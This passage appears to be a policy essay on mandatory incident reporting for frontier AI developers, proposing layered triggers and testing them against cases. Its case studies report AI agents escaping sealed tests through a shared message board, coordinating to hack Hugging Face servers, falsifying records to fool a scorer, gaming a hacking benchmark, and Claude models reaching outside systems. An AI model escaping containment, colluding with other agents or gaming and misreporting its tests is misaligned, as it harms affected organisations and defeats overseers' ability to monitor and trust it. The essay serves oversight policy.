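Anomaly rates share the weaknesses of whatever they count, and developers can also inflate the baseline. A developer that knows its first six months will set the baseline has a reason to look harder for cases during those months than afterwards. Suppose it catches 90% of cases at first and confirms 30 a week, which means about 33 are occurring. If it later catches only 60%, it will still confirm 30 a week when 50 are occurring, so the reported rate will stay flat even though cases have risen by half. An auditor who planted the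 same test cases before and after the baseline was set would see the detection rate fall.

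## How could several triggers work together in one rule?

Combining triggers helps because a developer can keep one number low more easily than several at once, especially when some come from its users or outside testers. It also helps because the main designs for a reporting rule fail on different problems.

### Three designs

A law could list a few events that developers must report, then add a duty to report anything else officials clearly need to know. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue for something close to this in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They would base reporting on whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure. This design works best for events that have never happened before, because nobody could have calculated a normal rate for them. Legislators can also write the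 list now, without waiting for data. But the design depends on an employee recognising a reportable event when she sees one, and it can't detect a harm that builds gradually, with no first event to report.

Numeric triggers set by a regulator work best for a sudden rise in a common harm at a company that would rather not discuss it, as with the Grok images. Nobody has to decide whether the rise is "serious", so that decision can't delay the report. However, the regulator has to know roughly what level is normal, and it can't set a number for a harm that nobody has defined.

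When companies report data on a schedule, without a trigger, officials can find problems that nobody thought to define, or that only look strange next to another company's figures. Arnold and Llerena point out that a mandatory monthly report also removes a reason to skip risk assessments. A company has that reason if it must report only when it has carried out an assessment and nothing requires a thorough one. But somebody in the government still has to notice the problem in the data, a weakness that the audit of car safety data exposed.

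### A layered rule

These designs can be combined, with the shortest deadlines for single events and the longest for routine figures:

| Layer | What the developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Stolen weights; a model getting into outside systems, or onto the internet from a test that was meant to be sealed; one confirmed case of very severe misuse; a claim of death or serious injury; anything else that greatly changes the known danger | A short notice in 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger, and a full report in 30 days |
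| Capability scores | The upper end of a score's interval crosses a fixed line | 7 days, and always before release or regular internal use |
| Rates | Sampled misuse, one version's share of complaints, or the weekly count of a harm passes its alarm level | 7 days, with an explanation in 30 |
| Monthly return | Raw counts, amount of use, detection rates, complaints, and changes of model or method | The 15th of the next month |

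Suppose an update on Monday 2 March makes a chatbot agree with users' delusions far more often, and the alarm goes off only when a rise lasts two weeks. The developer must report by 22 March. If the rule required only the monthly return, the same figures would arrive on 15 April, and an official would still have to notice the rise.

Information from one layer can also improve another. Monthly returns give the regulator the baselines it needs to set alarm levels. Event reports build up a list of confirmed harms, so the regulator can check how many the alarms caught. All four layers should cover models that a company uses only internally.

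### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to May, when the company was training new research models. Many of the agents in training were supposed to work alone and offline. On 12 May one of them left a note on a server that supplied agents with software, asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access at about that time.

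On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to agents using the message board during a hacking test called ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board.

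The agents had a new one by 8 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on it and more than 70,000 messages and files sent by them. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. After another alert, OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

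It is doubtful that any law required OpenAI to disclose anything. Only the clause on deception in the three state laws could have applied, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in met all of its conditions. Mission Local reports that a California emergency services official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR's findings came out 16 days later. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had successfully falsified part of the record of what they did. They were trying to fool the test's scorer, so the falsification might still not satisfy the clause on deception. But the official had ruled out a report before the public evidence on deception existed, and incident reports are meant to uncover such evidence.

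European law may not have helped either. The EU's duties apply once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and the model that did most of the hacking never was. (A version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, played a smaller part, so there is room for argument.)

Under the layered rule, the date of the first notice would have depended on which of OpenAI's discoveries started the 72 hours:

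| What OpenAI learned | Notice due | Timing relative to the first breach of Hugging Face's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents had reached the internet (about 26 May) | About 29 May | 43 days before |
| Agents were using a message board in a hacking test (27 June) | 30 June | 11 days before |
| Someone had taken over the server (5 July) | 8 July | 3 days before |
| Its agents had probably hacked Hugging Face (20 July) | 23 July | 12 days after |

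An early notice might have changed nothing, since OpenAI's own staff knew more than an official would have learned from a two-paragraph notice, and they let the test go on. But a second notice about the same server a month later would have been harder to dismiss, because the official reading it would have had the first one on file. At OpenAI, the people who saw the May activity and the people who handled the July outage apparently never connected the two events.

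A capability score would have come too late, because the break-in happened during the test that would have produced it. The score might also have been wrong. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents worked out how to generate the answers without doing the hacking, and METR's understanding is that the scorer would have accepted them. If agents had cheated on all 198, the score would have risen by 22 percentage points with no gain in ability.

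A rate trigger looks better in principle. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents had probed off-limits systems and sent each other unauthorised messages more and more often. Either trend could have set off an alarm before July if OpenAI had been counting these events, but its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding, not research runs. The company says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it expanded that monitoring after the incident and tuned the software for the historical review using what it had learned from the investigation.

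Nearly all the evidence about the early warnings comes from OpenAI. METR's team and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at the company. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could redact anything that wasn't public. The scope excluded what staff saw in May and how the company responded.

California is now trying to get more information through the courts. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and held back "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every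 major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Either way, four months after the break-in the state was still asking for a list of incidents that a monthly return would have contained.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Willison (2026) dates the earliest case to April and quotes totals of three incidents and six runs out of 141,006, with four of the six runs affecting the same organisation.

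By 9 September, a fourth incident had followed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. It has since given METR broader access than OpenAI did, including access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

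These four don't include a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in the institute's test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access. An event trigger limited to escapes from a sealed test would miss this case, so the first layer also covers getting into outside systems.

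The April incident is a harder problem for an event trigger than anything that happened at OpenAI. If the 72 hours run from discovery, Anthropic would have had nothing to report until it searched, and it searched because a competitor had been embarrassed. Random sampling wouldn't have solved this, because only six of 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 10,000 runs would have missed all six 64% of the time. A rate trigger would also have had very few cases to count.

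The remedy is to require developers to search the transcripts of every hacking test for signs of contact with outside systems, and to confirm in the monthly return that they have done so. Software can do most of the searching, and there are few privacy concerns because the transcripts come from tests of models rather than from customers. Under this requirement, Anthropic would probably have found the April case by the middle of May, before OpenAI's agents reached the internet.

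### Would each measure have fired?

| Case | Event trigger | Capability score | Misuse signals | Complaints | Rise above normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Late May, on OpenAI's data | No, the test was still running | No, no customer was involved | 16 July at the earliest, on Hugging Face's data | May or June, if OpenAI had been counting |
| Anthropic's four incidents | From April, if Anthropic had searched its transcripts | Possibly, but not because of the breaches | No | None seems to have led to the discovery | No, too few cases |
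| Grok images | Late December, on public posts, if one sexualised image of a child is enough | No | Perhaps never, on xAI's confirmed violations | Some reached X, but no count is public | About 1 January, on xAI's image counts |
| Distressed ChatGPT users | No, there is no first event | No | No, distress isn't misuse | Not on the complaints sent to the FTC | Unknown, as OpenAI has published one measurement |

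For comparison, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter about the Grok images on 16 January.

The table makes the triggers look better than they are because it includes only cases that became news. It can't show how often the same triggers would have fired when nothing was wrong. The message board's importance is easy to see now, but in May it was presumably one oddity among many. Arnold and Llerena quote an earlier METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Requiring a separate report for every attempt would overwhelm the regulator, so attempts belong in the monthly counts and only contact with outside systems should need its own notice, although this distinction also relies on hindsight.

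A regulator could get fairer evidence by testing a trigger on old records. One team would set the alarm levels using data up to, say, March. Another would apply them to later months and count both the false alarms and the real problems detected.

### Who should set the numbers?

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is a recent example of what to avoid. It gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. But Congress left the details, including which incidents count, to a rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and nobody has to file a report under the act until that rule takes effect.

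The rule was due in October 2025 but was first postponed to May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). Companies had complained that the proposed definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA scheduled public meetings for the spring, but a lapse in funding delayed them until June. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) gave September as a possible date for the final rule, but on September 21 Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026) still described it as unfinished.

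That is about four and a half years. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a capability threshold that took that long to write would be 15 doublings out of date by the time it was finished.

A statute should therefore contain the parts that don't need data: the list of events, the deadlines, the monthly return and the penalties, all of which would apply from the first day. An agency should set and revise the numbers, because a legislature is too slow. The statute should also contain provisional alarm levels that take effect if the agency misses its deadline, so that delay doesn't leave developers without a rule. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does only part of this. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists three sets of rules that Commerce must write within 180 days, and none of them concerns numbers that would trigger a report.

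A standards body should set the methods, such as how to run a hacking test or what counts as one task. Counting rules can change a figure greatly. For example, the attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, 41 servers or 700 agents. One open problem that Sidhu and colleagues list is whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

Developers should supply data and comment on proposals, but they shouldn't set the alarm levels. This is hard to arrange because they know the most. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that a body which keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence by the most technically capable party it deals with. She proposes using the ordinary procedure for federal rules, in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone and gives reasons for each change. But that procedure is partly why CIRCIA is late.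 A reasonable compromise is to let the agency adjust an alarm level quickly within limits set in advance, for example by up to a quarter either way, and to require the full procedure for anything larger.

### Starting with a trial period

For the first year, developers could file event reports and monthly returns with no numeric triggers for rates. The regulator would learn how much each count normally varies, and developers would find out which figures they can't yet produce. During that year, developers should face penalties for failing to file or for filing false figures, but not for bad results. This might also reduce the temptation to inflate the baseline, though auditors would still have to check for it. Capability lines could apply from the start, since the regulator can set them without a baseline.

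Each number should then have a review date, perhaps every year for capability lines and every two years for rates. Categories need reviewing too. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a scheme based on the technology of ten years ago would put most of today's incidents under "other". The old number should stay in force until the agency replaces it. If numbers expired unless renewed, a company that disliked one would only have to delay the review.

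Small developers could file returns every six months and skip the rate triggers, which wouldn't work on their small counts. They should still report events, as the FRONTIER Act requires of every frontier developer, and capability scores, because a small company's model can also be dangerous. The lighter duties on rates should depend on the number of users, not revenue, or the developer of a popular free chatbot could qualify. Khan worries that audit and testing requirements act as a tollbooth for start-ups just as they reach the frontier. A year's notice before the full duties begin would reduce this burden.

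### Objections to numeric triggers

Khan criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework for relying on measurements that don't exist, and the same criticism applies to many reporting rules. Nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development, so a regulator that picked a number anyway would be measuring something else. This is a good reason to cover those dangers with events and written descriptions, as the layered rule does, instead of numeric triggers. The objection is much weaker for counts of sexualised images or deleted files. Numeric triggers will therefore cover familiar harms better than the most feared ones, and no drafting can fix that yet.

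A numerical threshold can also give false comfort. A developer just below it will be tempted to advertise that it is "within federal limits", and its customers may believe it. The statute can provide that staying below a threshold proves nothing about safety and is no defence in court, and the monthly return will still show the regulator how close the figure is. How much comfort is justified depends on the trigger. In the worked example at the start, with 10 real problems in 1,000 readings, the middle setting did not fire on about 942 readings, two of which hid a real problem. The chance of a problem was therefore about 0.2% when the trigger did not fire, compared with 1% across all readings. That difference is useful, but it depends on the example's assumption that the trigger catches 80% of problems, and nobody knows the real figure for AI.

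The burden on companies seems manageable. Reports under NHTSA's crash-reporting order are estimated to take about two hours each. A monthly return on a chatbot would take far longer, especially if the developer had to sample and label conversations. Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the work, such as requiring only a simple notice while engineers are still dealing with an incident and a thorough report afterwards. Sampling is expensive, but a company with hundreds of millions of users ought to be doing some of it anyway.

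The hardest objection to answer is that the agency may not be able to read all the reports it receives. Ten developers filing monthly would send 120 reports a year, and the cumulative alarm described earlier should add few needless ones. A dozen capable analysts could handle that, but a government would have to compete to hire them with the companies they would be checking. Arnold and Llerena add that reports do little good in a state agency with limited authority, and that some state laws restrict sharing them with anyone who could act.

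Outsiders can't easily tell whether an agency is keeping up, either. California's incident reports are exempt from public-records requests (CalMatters, 2025). At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A law could require the agency to reply to every alarm within 30 days and publish the number it hasn't answered. If that number kept growing, the agency should drop the least useful counts from the return before relaxing any of the event triggers.
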